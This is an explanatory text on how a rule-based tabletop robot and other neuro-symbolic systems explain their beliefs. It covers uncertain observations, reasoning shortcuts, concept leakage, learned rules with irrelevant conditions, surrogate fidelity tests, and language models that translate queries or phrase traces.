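Independence means that an error in one observation doesn't change the chance of errors in the others. This is doubtful when the observations come from the same image, because a shadow could distort both the apparent size and position of ob2. If the errors always occur together, all three observations are correct with probability 0.9. If they never coincide, the three 10% chances of error add up to 30%, so the probability that all three are correct is 0.7. The assumption therefore makes only a modest difference for three observations. For ten, independence gives about 0.35, but the true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

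These calculations also assume that a probability of 0.9 means the robot is right nine times out of ten. Mota and colleagues give an error rate of about 15% for recognising spatial relations, but they don't say whether this covers all relations or only those that passed the threshold. If 15% of the accepted relations are wrong, the software's probabilities for them are too high. With 0.85 for "below" and 0.9 for each size, the probability that all three reasons are correct would be about 0.69.

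Traces that end in actions have a similar weakness. Mota and colleagues estimate that about 15% of the robot's manipulations also go wrong. The robot may have a record of putting a cube on a block when the cube in fact slid off.

### Correcting a wrong observation

Mota and colleagues accept that treating probable observations as certain can lead to false conclusions, but they argue that nonmonotonic reasoning lets the robot recover from such errors, so its performance doesn't depend much on the exact threshold. The knowledge base includes "reality checks", which create an inconsistency when the robot's observations contradict its expectations. For example, if the robot picks up a book but its sensor doesn't confirm this, the robot can reason about the cause or act to gather more information.

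This works only if the robot encounters a contradiction. Suppose it mistakes a medium-sized cube for a small one, and nothing it later sees or does bears on the cube's size. The false literal then stays in the knowledge base and, because the robot treats size as fixed, can affect every later judgement about that cube.

A contradiction also doesn't show which belief is wrong. If the robot puts a cube on a block and the cameras then wrongly place the cube beside it, the robot can't tell from the contradiction alone whether the observation, the action or the rule about the action's effect is at fault. The learning software treats an unexpected observation as a sign that a causal law is missing, so a camera error could start a search for a law that doesn't exist. Mota and colleagues assume that mechanical failures are infrequent and exclude them from learning, but a persistent camera error might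 look like a regularity.

The robot may correct a false observation only after it has toppled a stack or given someone an explanation based on that observation. Mota and colleagues describe no step in which it would then correct what it had told that person.

### Adding probabilities to a trace

The simplest improvement would be to store each observation's probability and include it in the answer, as in "I observed this with probability 0.92". This would add very little overhead, but the listener would still have to work out how certain the conclusion was.

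Some systems calculate that as well. DeepProbLog combines a neural network with a probabilistic version of the logic programming language Prolog. The network assigns probabilities to concepts in an image, and the program adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that lead to a given conclusion. In symbols, for an image $x$, a combination of concepts $c$ and a conclusion $y$ that the rules determine from $c$:

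$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c\,:\,y \text{ follows from } c} P(c \mid x)$$

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use the example of a self-driving car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. For one image, the network gives a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. If we treat these as independent, there are four possibilities:

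| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The first three rows add up to a probability of 0.92 that the car should stop. An explanation could include this figure and the fact that most of it comes from the red light.

The drawback is the amount of computation. Each additional yes-or-no concept doubles the number of rows, so 30 concepts give over a billion. The general problem is #P-complete, which means it belongs to a class of counting problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. DeepProbLog compiles the rules into a circuit that can reuse parts of the sum, which often, but not always, makes the calculation manageable.

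Combining the probabilities of separate traces isn't a safe way around this. For the large ball on the rubber duck, suppose the robot makes four independent observations, each with probability 0.9: the ball is above the duck, the duck's surface is irregular, the ball is large and the duck is small. The trace that uses the surface needs two of these, so its probability is 0.81. The trace that uses the sizes needs three, so its probability is 0.729. If the traces were independent, at least one would hold with a probability of

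$$1 - (0.19 \times 0.271) \approx 0.949$$

But this is impossible, because both traces require the ball to be above the duck, and that has a probability of only 0.9. The correct calculation counts the shared observation once:

$$0.9 \times \big(1 - 0.1 \times (1 - 0.9^2)\big) \approx 0.883$$

Default negation would make the calculation harder for the tabletop robot. When an observation is missing, the robot may draw a conclusion that it wouldn't otherwise draw, so a program would also have to work out what the robot would believe without each observation.

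Logic Tensor Networks avoid the long sum by using fuzzy logic, which gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. This can be faster, but two logically equivalent rules may get different degrees of truth. For example, if "and" means multiplication and A has degree 0.9, then "A and A" has degree 0.81.

### The red light that isn't there

All these calculations assume that the network's "red light" output responds to red lights. The problem of connecting a symbol with the right things in the world is called symbol grounding. It is especially difficult when developers train the concept-recognising network only through the rules that use those concepts.

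Marconato and colleagues mainly discuss neuro-symbolic predictors, in which a neural network identifies concepts in an input and rules then determine a label from these concepts. Developers usually train the network on labels alone, because having people mark every concept is expensive. In the driving example, each image comes with the correct action, "stop" or "go", but not with the locations of red lights and pedestrians. The concepts' names come from the rules, and nothing in the training directly connects those names with what they refer to.

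This can lead to a **reasoning shortcut**, in which the system predicts the labels accurately and obeys the rules but has connected its concepts to the wrong things. Suppose a network mistakes every red light for a pedestrian and every pedestrian for a red light. Under the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", it makes no errors:

| On the road | Network's output | Correct action | Car's action |
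|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go | go |
| red light only | pedestrian only | stop | stop |
| pedestrian only | red light only | stop | stop |
| both | both | stop | stop |

In the third row, the car stops for a pedestrian but gives a red light as the reason. The explanation is sound, because the car applied its rule correctly, and faithful, because the "red light" output did make the car stop. But there is no red light on the road, and even the most detailed record of the car's reasoning would contain the same mistake.

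The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network with different rules. Suppose it is installed in an ambulance that may pass a red light in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is in the way. When only a pedestrian is present, the network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", so the ambulance drives on. When only a red light is present, the network outputs "pedestrian", so the ambulance stops when it could have kept going.

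Shortcuts can also undermine formal safety checks. Engineers might prove that a car always stops when its network outputs "pedestrian", but with this network they would have proved only that the car stops at red lights.

### When shortcuts arise

Two conditions make a shortcut possible. The rules must allow the right label to follow from the wrong concepts, and the network must be flexible enough to learn the wrong connection. To put this more precisely, let $g$ be the true combination of concepts in an image, $\alpha(g)$ the combination that the network outputs, and $\beta$ the function that gives the label under the rules. The network has learned a shortcut if $\alpha$ differs from the correct mapping but

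$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)$$

for every combination $g$ in the training data.

We can count these shortcuts in the driving example. "Go" follows from only one combination, so the network has to identify that one correctly. "Stop" follows from three, and the network can map each of them to any of the three without changing the action. That gives $3^3 = 27$ mappings, one correct and 26 shortcuts. In one of the shortcuts, the network outputs "red light" alone whenever a red light, a pedestrian, or both are present. If every combination had its own label, there would be no shortcuts.

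More data doesn't always help. The table above already covers every combination of red lights and pedestrians, so a network with swapped concepts would score perfectly on any number of additional images. A test that checks only the actions can't reveal the mistake either. The labels give no basis for selecting the correct network during training, because both networks fit them equally well.

In other cases, the training data is the problem. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a network has to learn to read handwritten digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, rule this out. The first fixes the value of the 5, and the other digits follow.

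*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the interchangeable roles of red lights and pedestrians. A symmetry can survive even when the rules connect all the concepts. For example, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, the network may be able to shift all the values without breaking a rule. Marconato and colleagues describe a procedure from this work that uses answer set programming to check whether the rules allow only the intended meanings. Another tool estimates the number of possible shortcuts before training.

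Once a network exists, the most direct test is to compare its concepts with human labels, but the choice of measure matters. One measure, called concept collapse, shows whether the network has merged several real concepts into one. It can't detect a network that labels red lights as pedestrians and pedestrians as red lights, because that network still keeps the two concepts separate.

### Concept labels, multiple tasks and ensembles

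Concept labels address the problem directly. If people label the pedestrians in the training images, training can correct a network that mistakes them for red lights. But a very flexible network might learn the labelled combinations of concepts and still get others wrong, so in the worst case people would have to label every combination, or 65,536 of them for 16 yes-or-no concepts.

A less laborious method uses prototypes. Developers label a few examples of each concept, and the network classifies new inputs by their similarity to these examples. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) found that prototypes greatly reduced shortcuts in several kinds of neuro-symbolic model. One test used a system that learned by working backwards from the correct label. After pretraining and further supervision on a small set of labelled examples and altered copies of them, the system could identify concepts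 that nobody had labelled.

In Marconato and colleagues' comparison, concept labels and prototypes each prevented all shortcuts on benchmarks with handwritten digits and simple shapes, but neither prevented all of them on a benchmark of real dashcam images. Two methods that don't need concept labels also failed to prevent all shortcuts on the dashcam images. One infers likely concepts from the correct action, and the other encourages the network to use a wider range of concepts.

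Training on **multiple tasks** reduces the number of shortcuts when the tasks require distinctions that a single task doesn't. Suppose that developers train the driving network on both the ordinary rule and the emergency rule, that the software is told when there is an emergency, and that the network interprets images the same way under both rules. "Nothing on the road" and "red light only" now each have a unique pair of correct actions, one for each rule. Only "pedestrian only" and "both" still share a pair, so the number of shortcuts falls from 26 to three. The remaining three involve mistakes about whether there is a red light when a pedestrian is present. They can still produce false explanations, but the car takes the right action under both rules.

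Developers have to choose the extra task carefully. In the digits example, adding the task of identifying the larger digit rules out the original shortcut but allows others. Marconato and colleagues say that learning the product as well as the sum leaves only the correct reading. This isn't quite true of their two examples, because a network could swap 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, without changing either result. Adding the example 5 + 3 = 8 would rule out these swaps.

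Ensembles can reveal which concepts to distrust, though they don't remove shortcuts. Developers train several networks on the same task and encourage them to find different solutions. When only a pedestrian is on the road, one network might output "pedestrian" and another "red light". Averaging the outputs gives each concept a probability of 0.5, so users can see that the labels don't determine what these concepts mean. If there were no shortcuts, networks that fitted the labels perfectly would have to agree. But agreement doesn't prove that there are no shortcuts, because the networks could all have learned the same one.

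A single network usually gives no such warning, because neuro-symbolic predictors tend to be very confident even about concepts they have connected to the wrong things. A swapped "red light" would probably pass a threshold of 0.9 like the tabletop robot's.

Most of these networks also treat concepts as independent, which makes it hard for them to express this kind of uncertainty. If a network assigned independent probabilities of 0.5 to "pedestrian" and "red light", it would assign 0.25 to neither being present, and therefore to driving on. An ensemble avoids this because it averages the probabilities of whole combinations of concepts, and every network in it detects a pedestrian, a red light or both.

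In experiments with bears, an ensemble method, 5 to 10 networks were enough to make the system noticeably better at identifying unreliable concepts. People can then label the most uncertain concepts first, so they need to provide fewer labels. Marconato and colleagues also report on NeSyDM (2026), which trains a single network that doesn't treat the concepts as independent. It matched or outperformed bears at estimating its own uncertainty and at recognising concepts in unfamiliar kinds of data.

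### Leakage

A concept can be misleading even when the network seems to recognise it correctly. In **concept leakage**, a concept's numerical score carries information that isn't part of the concept. Marconato and colleagues point out that a driving network's "red light" output may also contain information about other objects.

Suppose a network gives "red light" a score of 0.95 at a red light, 0.05 on a clear road, and 0.4 when a cyclist is crossing. If developers count any score above 0.5 as "red light", the network is right every time. But a later part of the system might have learned to brake whenever the score exceeds 0.3. The car would then stop for cyclists even though "cyclist" isn't one of its concepts. An explanation that used the scores would attribute the stop to a red light, and one that used only yes-or-no concepts would include no reason for it.

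This kind of leakage can happen only if a later stage uses the score itself. The tabletop robot's threshold keeps its rules from using information hidden in the scores, because once an observation becomes a literal, the rules receive the same input whether its score was 0.91 or 0.99. The threshold also hides the robot's uncertainty.

### How the tabletop robot learned its spatial words

The tabletop robot is also less exposed to reasoning shortcuts, because it learned what "below" means from examples of spatial relations that people had labelled, not from whether its plans succeeded. People's feedback continues to refine its histograms. If the robot had learned to use "below" for "above", its descriptions would not have matched the labels.

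The labels help fix what the robot's words mean in a way that some of its rules couldn't. For example, the rule that links "below" with "above" would still hold if the robot had the two words swapped. Other rules are less symmetrical. If the words were swapped, the rule against picking up an object that is below another would prevent the robot from taking the top cube off a stack, and someone would soon notice.

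A robot that learns a word from labelled examples can still misapply it to new scenes. Mota and colleagues' 15% error rate is for such a robot. The examples may also not settle borderline cases, such as whether a ball leaning against a cube is beside it or partly above it. A trace that ends in "I observed the ball above the cube" doesn't show how close the scene was to being a borderline case.

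## Learned rules and neural classifiers

A trace can end in a false belief if one of its rules is bad, even when the robot's observations are accurate. The tabletop robot learns some of its rules from a few dozen examples, and many of these rules contain conditions that don't belong. It also uses a neural network for some judgements.

### From a surprise to a rule

In the method of Mota and colleagues, the type of rule that the robot looks for depends on how an action's outcome differed from its predictions:

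- If an expected result doesn't occur, the robot looks for a missing executability condition. For example, it tries to pick up a cube and expects to be holding it, but its hand is empty.
- If an unexpected result occurs, the robot looks for a missing causal law. For example, it puts a cube on a block without knowing what putting down does, then observes that the cube is on the block.

To collect examples, the robot simulates the action from many starting states. For each simulation, it records the relevant literals and whether the outcome was consistent with its expectations. A literal is relevant if it mentions something involved in the action, including the robot. The software then replaces names with variables, so what the robot learns about a purple cube can apply to any object.

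Mota and colleagues say that the knowledge base provides the model for these simulations. This is puzzling, because a simulation that used only the robot's incomplete rules could never contradict them. The simulator presumably contains the rule the robot lacks, or physics with the same effect.

The robot summarises the examples in a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads from each example to a label. At each point, the software chooses the question that most reduces the entropy, a measure of how mixed the labels are. If $p$ is the proportion of examples with an inconsistent outcome, the entropy is

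$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Suppose the robot simulates 20 pick-ups and ten fail, exactly the ones where the object is below another object. The entropy starts at 1, its maximum. Asking whether the object is below another one separates the failures from the successes and reduces the entropy to 0. A different question would leave the entropy at 1 if half of the pick-ups failed for each of its answers.

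### The rule against picking up covered objects

Mota and colleagues show part of a tree that the robot grew after they removed its rule against picking up an object that is below another. The root is the action of picking up $O_1$, and the questions in the tree are whether $O_1$ is below something, whether the robot is holding something, and whether $O_1$ is above something.

A branch becomes a candidate rule if it passes two thresholds. At least 95% of the examples at its end must have the same label (purity), and at least 5% of the training examples must support the branch (support). Every example at the end of the "below" branch was inconsistent, so the software turned the branch into a rule:

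$$\neg occurs(pickup(R, O_1), I) \leftarrow below(O_1, O_2, I)$$

This is the rule in the first line of the trace for the purple cube. Another branch of the tree ends with four examples, two of them inconsistent. The tree labels that branch "inconsistent" because half of the examples are enough for a label, but the branch does not meet the purity threshold for becoming a rule.

The robot then checks its candidate rules on examples it didn't use to grow the tree. *Combining Commonsense Reasoning and Knowledge Acquisition to Guide Deep Learning in Robotics* describes this check for rules about stability and occlusion (whether one object hides another). The software grows a tree from a random half of the labelled examples and discards any candidate with less than 5% support in the other half. It does this 100 times with different halves and keeps the rules it finds in more than 40 rounds. The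 repetition matters because the support threshold is low. With 50 examples, 25 go into each tree, and two of those are enough to support a branch.

### Merging and forgetting

The robot may learn several versions of the same rule, such as these two:

$$\neg stable(A) \leftarrow above(A, B),\ irregular(B)$$

$$\neg stable(A) \leftarrow above(A, B),\ irregular(B),\ large(B)$$

The software groups rules that have the same head and share at least one condition. It builds a program for every combination of one rule from each group, tests each program on ten labelled scenes, and keeps the rules from the most accurate program. The longer rule should score lower if the scenes include something on a small object with an irregular surface. If they don't, both rules may score the same.

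If applied exactly as described, this step could also delete a correct rule. The rule about irregular surfaces and the rule about large objects on small ones both have the condition $above(A, B)$, so they would be in the same group, and the robot would keep only one. It would then have only one of the two reasons to think that the large ball on the rubber duck is unstable. Some of the rules in the 2022 experiments avoid this by using a single summary condition, such as "has a small base".

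Rules that the robot doesn't use lose strength. After $n$ steps, a rule's strength is

$$strength = e^{-\alpha n}$$

where $\alpha$ starts at 1. The robot deletes the rule when its strength falls below 0.1. An unused rule has a strength of about 0.14 after two steps and 0.05 after three, so it lasts for only two steps. If the robot uses or relearns the rule after one step, the strength returns to 1 and $\alpha$ falls to 0.5. The rule then survives four steps without use.

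In a test over ten learning cycles, this process removed five of eight rules, including one under which an object is never occluded if it is above another object. Under one of the three remaining rules, an object is stable if it isn't above anything and doesn't have an irregular surface itself. The second condition is unnecessary, but the robot had relearned the rule in this form so often that it stayed strong.

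### How accurate the learned rules are

To test the learning method, Mota and colleagues removed five rules from the knowledge base and ran the learning algorithm 20 times. They removed three executability conditions and two causal laws:

- The robot can't pick up an object that is below another.
- It can't pick up an object while holding another.
- It can't put down an object that it isn't holding.
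- After it picks up an object, the object is in its hand.
- After it puts an object down, the object is no longer in its hand.

They measured precision, the percentage of learned rules that were correct, and recall, the percentage of missing rules that the robot recovered.

| What counts as an error | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference from the original rule | 69.2% | 78.3% |
| Any difference except superfluous conditions | 96% | 95.1% |

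Mota and Sridharan had reported the same figures in 2020. The two precision figures differ by 26.8 percentage points, so more than a quarter of the learned rules were correct except for a condition that didn't belong. The researchers could identify these conditions by comparing the learned rules with the originals, but nobody has a list of the rules a working robot is missing.

The method had 98% precision and 100% recall on state constraints about stability and occlusion, but 78% precision and 62% recall on defaults. Defaults have exceptions by definition, so the researchers had to lower the purity threshold from 95% to 70% to find any. At the lower threshold, the software has trouble distinguishing a default with many exceptions from a coincidence.

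### A true reason that makes no difference

One of the published rules with a superfluous condition concerns putting things down:

$$\neg in\_hand(R, O_1, I+1) \leftarrow occurs(putdown(R, O_1, O_2), I),\ \neg in\_hand(R, O_5, I)$$

Under this rule, the robot is no longer holding an object after putting it down, provided that it wasn't holding some other object, $O_5$. The condition about $O_5$ is irrelevant, but it could get into the examples because it mentions the robot, which is involved in the action.

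Suppose the robot puts the blue cube on the table and a person asks why it believes it is no longer holding the cube. If the answer includes all the rule's conditions, the robot will reply, "Because I put the blue cube on the table, and I was not holding the apple." The apple had nothing to do with why the cube left the robot's hand, but the trace is still sound because the rule is in the knowledge base and its body holds. The trace is also faithful if the solver used this rule to derive the belief.

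The choice of the apple is also arbitrary. If there are seven objects on the table, the robot isn't holding any of the other six, so six versions of the rule apply. The tracing program picks one at random, so the next answer might include the pig instead.

This condition does little harm to the robot's predictions, because the robot holds one object at a time and there is almost always an object it isn't holding. An accuracy test is therefore unlikely to expose the condition. The condition about large objects in the earlier example is more harmful. A person who hears that a stack is unstable "because the duck has an irregular surface and is large" might replace the duck with a smaller one. The new stack would also fall, and the robot might not predict it.

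### What a trace leaves out about a learned rule

A trace doesn't show how much evidence supports a learned rule. For the rule about irregular surfaces, it leaves out how many examples the robot had, whether they were simulated, and how many contradicted the rule. A branch with 20 examples meets the 95% threshold even if one contradicts the rule. The resulting rule has no exceptions, so the robot treats a 95% regularity as a certainty. For a default, up to 30% of the examples may contradict it.

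The software already calculates these figures, so the robot could report them with little extra computation. It could say, "The duck has an irregular surface, and 19 of the 20 objects I saw on such surfaces fell." It could also give the number of rounds in which it found the rule, but a listener might misread that figure. All 100 rounds draw on the same examples, so finding a rule in 80 of them is much weaker evidence than finding it in 80 separate experiments.

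A rule's strength is also easy to misunderstand because it measures how often and how recently the robot used or relearned the rule. A correct rule about a rare situation can fade, and a bad rule can stay strong because the robot keeps applying it. In the experiment with defaults, one rule that survived all ten cycles was that an object is unstable if it is above another object. That may have been true of most stacks in the training images, but it would be a poor reason for calling a solid tower of two cubes unstable.

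### When the network decides

When the rules don't settle a question about stability or occlusion, the robot still uses them to choose which part of the image to pass to its convolutional neural network. For a question about stability, it finds the rules with "stable" or "not stable" as their head and looks at the relations in their bodies. If one of these is "above", it selects the objects that are above one another. In one image, it selects a stack made up of a duck, a red can and a white cube, and ignores a nearby mug and pitcher.

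The researchers used two existing network designs. Lenet, originally built to read handwritten digits, takes images of 56 by 56 pixels, and the larger Alexnet takes images of 227 by 227. Each network predicts whether the stack is stable and whether each object is occluded. The researchers trained the networks only on regions from images that the rules failed to label correctly. As a result, Lenet needed only about 600 training images to reach 77% accuracy when combined with the rules, compared with about 1,000 on its own.

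The robot's explanations also have a gap whenever it uses the neural network, because there is no rule to trace. At best, the robot could report that its classifier had labelled the stack unstable.

The robot learns its rules from the same labelled images used to train the network. Mota and colleagues write that, for this reason, their approach "also helps understand the behavior of the deep networks." The 2022 paper says more cautiously that it helps "(indirectly)". Both papers leave a closer study of the networks to future work.

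Once the robot has learned such a rule, it uses the rule instead of the network for later images of the same kind. A trace of those later judgements can be faithful, but the rule has replaced the network rather than explained it.

### Same labels, different features

Shared training data isn't enough to show that a rule and a network have the same basis for a judgement. Suppose the training images contain only two kinds of lower object: yellow ducks, which have irregular surfaces, and blue cubes, which are flat. Everything on a duck falls and everything on a cube stays up. Surface and colour both separate the images perfectly, so the labels give no reason to prefer one over the other. Suppose the decision tree uses surface and the network responds to colour. They agree on every training image, but not on new combinations:

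| Lower object | Rule (surface) | Network (colour) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow, irregular | unstable | unstable | falls |
| blue, flat | stable | stable | stays up |
| blue, irregular | unstable | stable | falls |
| yellow, flat | stable | unstable | stays up |

If a person asks why the network judged a ball on a yellow duck to be unstable, the rule gives the answer "because the duck has an irregular surface". This correctly explains why the ball will fall, but not why the network made its judgement. If someone painted the duck blue, the network would call the stack stable. The two separate systems have learned to use different features. This differs from a reasoning shortcut, in which a concept has the wrong name.

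The agreement can remain high on new images. In a test with 490 yellow ducks, 490 blue cubes, ten blue ducks and ten yellow cubes, the rule and the network would agree on 980 of the 1,000 images, or 98%, even though they share no features.

The real training images allowed similar confusions. The researchers varied the lighting and backgrounds but used only a few irregular objects, such as a duck and a mug, so a network could learn to recognise the duck without learning anything about surfaces. They also varied how well the stacked objects lined up, which made some stacks stable and others unstable. They suggest that the network may detect this alignment from the pixels. None of the learned rules they list has a condition for alignment, so the network may be using a feature that the rules can't express.

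Backgrounds also affected accuracy. When Lenet worked alone on whole images, it was about 65% accurate with one background for every ten training images and about 62% accurate when each of 100 images had its own. The version that received only selected regions had similar accuracy whatever the number of backgrounds. Since no rule includes the background, this suggests that selecting the region with rules removed at least this influence.

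### Surrogates and fidelity

Researchers often explain a complicated model with a surrogate, a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, that imitates it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the usual method of training the surrogate on the complicated model's outputs instead of the correct labels. The surrogate's fidelity is the percentage of cases in which the two models agree.

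By this definition, the robot's learned rules aren't surrogates, because the robot learns them from the correct labels. If the network classifies a solid tower as unstable, the tree is still trained with the label "stable" for that tower. The rules therefore contain no information about the network's mistakes and can't help a designer find out what went wrong.

Training rules on the model's outputs is an improvement, but the rules may still reach those outputs for different reasons. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 methods for explaining random forests, which combine the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. The comparison covered 11 simulated problems and 67 real data sets. Unlike a neural network, a forest has a readable list of the variables it uses, so the researchers could compare the methods' reasons as well as their predictions.

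The two comparisons often gave different results. On problems with simple additive effects, a linear formula matched the forest's predictions closely but used different variables. On two other problems, the method that best reproduced the forest's use of variables was the worst at reproducing its predictions. Mairhöfer and colleagues also included an ordinary decision tree trained on the correct outcomes, much like the robot's. On a noisy version of a digit-recognition task, this tree matched the forest's predictions better than any method designed to explain the forest. So close agreement with a model's predictions doesn't show that a tree was trained on that model.

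*ReasonX* (2026) describes a similar case with individual decisions. Two models correctly placed a person in the income group above 50K, but the rules for their decisions used different features. *ReasonX* also reports that a surrogate tree agreed with a more complex model in 92.1% of cases. A deeper tree would have agreed more often, but its rules would have been longer.

Fidelity can also vary from one type of case to another. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) trained linear formulas to imitate neural networks and measured how much of the variation in a network's output the formula captured. On Californian house prices, the figure was about 0.65 for districts with middle incomes but only 0.29 for those with the lowest incomes. On medical insurance costs, a formula captured 0.92 of the variation in the network's output. Yet it scored only 0.67 at predicting the actual costs, while a linear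 formula trained directly on the data scored 0.78 and the network scored 0.87. The small part of the network's behaviour that the formula missed included what made the network more accurate. Rules can have the same weakness as these formulas. A rule could match the robot's network on ordinary stacks but fail on the unusual ones people ask about.

### Evidence that would make a rule faithful

Proving that the surrogate and the model agree on every possible input would rule out such differences, but this is rarely practical. Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that even checking whether one decision tree is equivalent to a group of trees is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

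*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which looks for simple rules behind networks that make predictions from tables of data, uses four tests instead. In three of them, researchers compare outputs:

- The probabilities from the rule and the model must have a correlation of at least 0.85.
- Their accuracies must differ by no more than three percentage points.
- Their agreement on individual cases, corrected for chance, must be at least 0.8.

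The correction for chance uses Cohen's kappa, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The rule about surfaces would pass all three tests as an explanation of the network that responds to colour. The rule and the network agree on 98% of the 1,000 test images. Each classifies half of the stacks as unstable, so the chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.96. If both give probabilities of only 0 or 1, their correlation is also 0.96. The rule is right every time and the network is right 98% of the time, so their accuracies differ by two percentage points.

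In the fourth test, an intervention, researchers change something inside the model and see whether it behaves as the rule implies. For example, if a rule depends on one layer of a network, they disable the selective processing in the other layers. If the rule is right, this should presumably make little difference.

For the tabletop robot, researchers could expose the mistake with a simpler intervention on the images. They could change the duck's colour but not its surface, then its surface but not its colour. If the network used the surface, only the second change should affect its judgement. The researchers already generate scenes with a physics engine, so they could produce thousands of such pairs, and could shift the alignment of the blocks or swap the background in the same way. They would also have to train the rules on the network's own outputs, including its errors.

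A rule that passed these tests would correctly predict which changes to a scene alter the network's judgement. That is probably what most people want to know when they ask why the robot thinks a stack is unstable. The rule would still not describe the network's internal steps, because different calculations can depend on the same features.

To learn about those steps, researchers have to examine the network itself. The method in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) records which neurons are active when an image does or doesn't contain a certain feature, then builds a decision tree from their activity. The resulting rules connect the feature to particular neurons, so they contain information about the network that the robot's rules lack. But a network can encode a feature without using it. If some neurons in the robot's network responded to irregular surfaces, researchers would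 still have to alter those neurons' activity to see whether the judgement about the stack changed.

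## Language models that phrase, supply or replace the rules

Many robots now also use large language models, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models accept ordinary English, and they have picked up everyday knowledge that engineers would otherwise have to write as rules. A language model can do four jobs in a robot that explains itself:

- turn a person's question into a formal query;
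- turn a finished trace into prose;
- write rules or facts for the knowledge base;
- form a belief or choose an action itself.

How much a trace explains depends on which of these jobs the model does.

### Turning a question into a query

The tabletop robot's word lists would probably fail on a question like "Why leave the purple one alone once you'd dealt with the blue one?" A language model could translate the question into the literal that the tracing program needs, in this case that the robot did not pick up the purple cube at step 3. The trace covers everything from that literal onwards, but not how the model arrived at it.

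Suppose the model gets the time wrong and writes step 2. At step 2 the robot was still holding the blue cube, and its rules forbid picking up one object while holding another. The robot would answer, "Because I was holding the blue cube." Every inference in that trace is valid, but it answers a different question from the one the person asked. The person may conclude that the robot could have picked up the purple cube once its hand was empty, when in fact the blue cube was on top of it.

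A logic solver can't catch a mistake in translating a person's question into a formula. It only checks whether the formula follows from the rules, which is exactly defined. There is no exact definition of whether the formula matches what the person meant, because the person's meaning isn't itself a formula.

A puzzle from Szeider (2026), in *ASP-Bench*, can illustrate the difference. Knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Alice says that Bob is a knave, Bob says that Alice and Charlie are of the same type, and Charlie says that Alice is a knight. The only solution is that Bob is a knight and the other two are knaves. If a model mistranslated Charlie's statement as "Alice is a knave", the program would still have exactly one solution, but Alice would be the knight and the other two would be knaves. The solver would report no error, and a trace of the wrong answer would be sound.

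Language models can still be very good at this step. Szeider tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 128 problems described in English, half of them easy and half hard. The model wrote an answer set program, ran it, and used the error messages and results to revise it until it judged the program correct. A separate script, hidden from the model, checked each solution against the problem's requirements. The model solved every problem in every run, with two runs for each easy problem and three for each hard one, or 320 attempts in total. It ran code an average of 7.7 times for a hard problem and 26 times for the hardest, which involved assembling a DNA sequence.

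Earlier results were much weaker. The best reported accuracy on an older set of 200 problems was 58.5%, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote flawed programs for 17 of 21 graph problems. But the older benchmarks compared programs with a reference text, so they could reject correct programs that were worded differently. Szeider's problems also suit a language model, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write them and each description specifies exactly what the solution must contain. People don't talk to robots that precisely, and a robot has no hidden script to check whether it understood a question.

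Other researchers have tried to make the translation easier to inspect or more reliable. *Bridging Natural Language and ASP* (2025) generates the constraints of a logic puzzle by combining a language model with graphs that represent the meaning of each sentence. *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (2025) found that openly available models struggled to write answer set programs even with carefully designed prompts. It sampled partial programs from a model, kept those that the solver accepted and that could still lead to the known answer, and used them for training. This filtering relies on training puzzles that come with correct answers. When a person asks a robot a new question, the solver can still reject a program that doesn't run, but it has no correct answer to compare the result with.

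A simple safeguard is to translate the query back into English with a fixed template before answering it: "You are asking why I did not pick up the purple cube at step 2." The person can then correct the step if it is wrong. A second language model would be a poor choice for this translation because it might hide the mistake.

### Turning a trace into prose

When a language model only phrases the answer, the trace still covers all the reasoning that led to the belief, but the text may not match the trace. For the purple cube, a model might write, "I left the purple cube because I had just put the blue cube on it, and lifting both could have toppled them." The first reason is in the trace, but the model added the second. It sounds sensible, so a listener can't tell that the robot never considered whether the cubes would topple.

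*Blending Ontologies and Language Models to Generate Sound and Natural Robot Explanations* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a system of this type, and *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* describes it in full. A robot arm and a person inspect the metal cases of 12 solid-state drives for damage. The robot leaves any case it is unsure about for the person to check. The system explains how one run of this task compares with another.

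It prepares the material for an explanation in three stages:

1. For each run, the software calculates the number of inspections, the total time and a cost, which is the number of times the robot was unsure.
2. It stores these values in an ontology, where rules infer comparisons, such as that the run with the lower cost is cheaper. It also classifies each value as typical or atypical. A value is typical if it falls in the shortest interval that contains at least 68% of the values from all runs, and a run is typical if all three of its values are.
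3. An existing algorithm, ACXON, retrieves facts about how two runs differ and joins them into a text. The user can choose among three levels of detail.

The retrieved text is accurate but awkward. One example begins "'Plan X' is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than" and names Plan Y only after two more comparisons. The text also differs from the tabletop robot's traces because ACXON selects facts close to the two runs in the knowledge base and doesn't follow the rules that support a belief. It includes the two costs and the fact that one run is cheaper, but not the rule that connects them.

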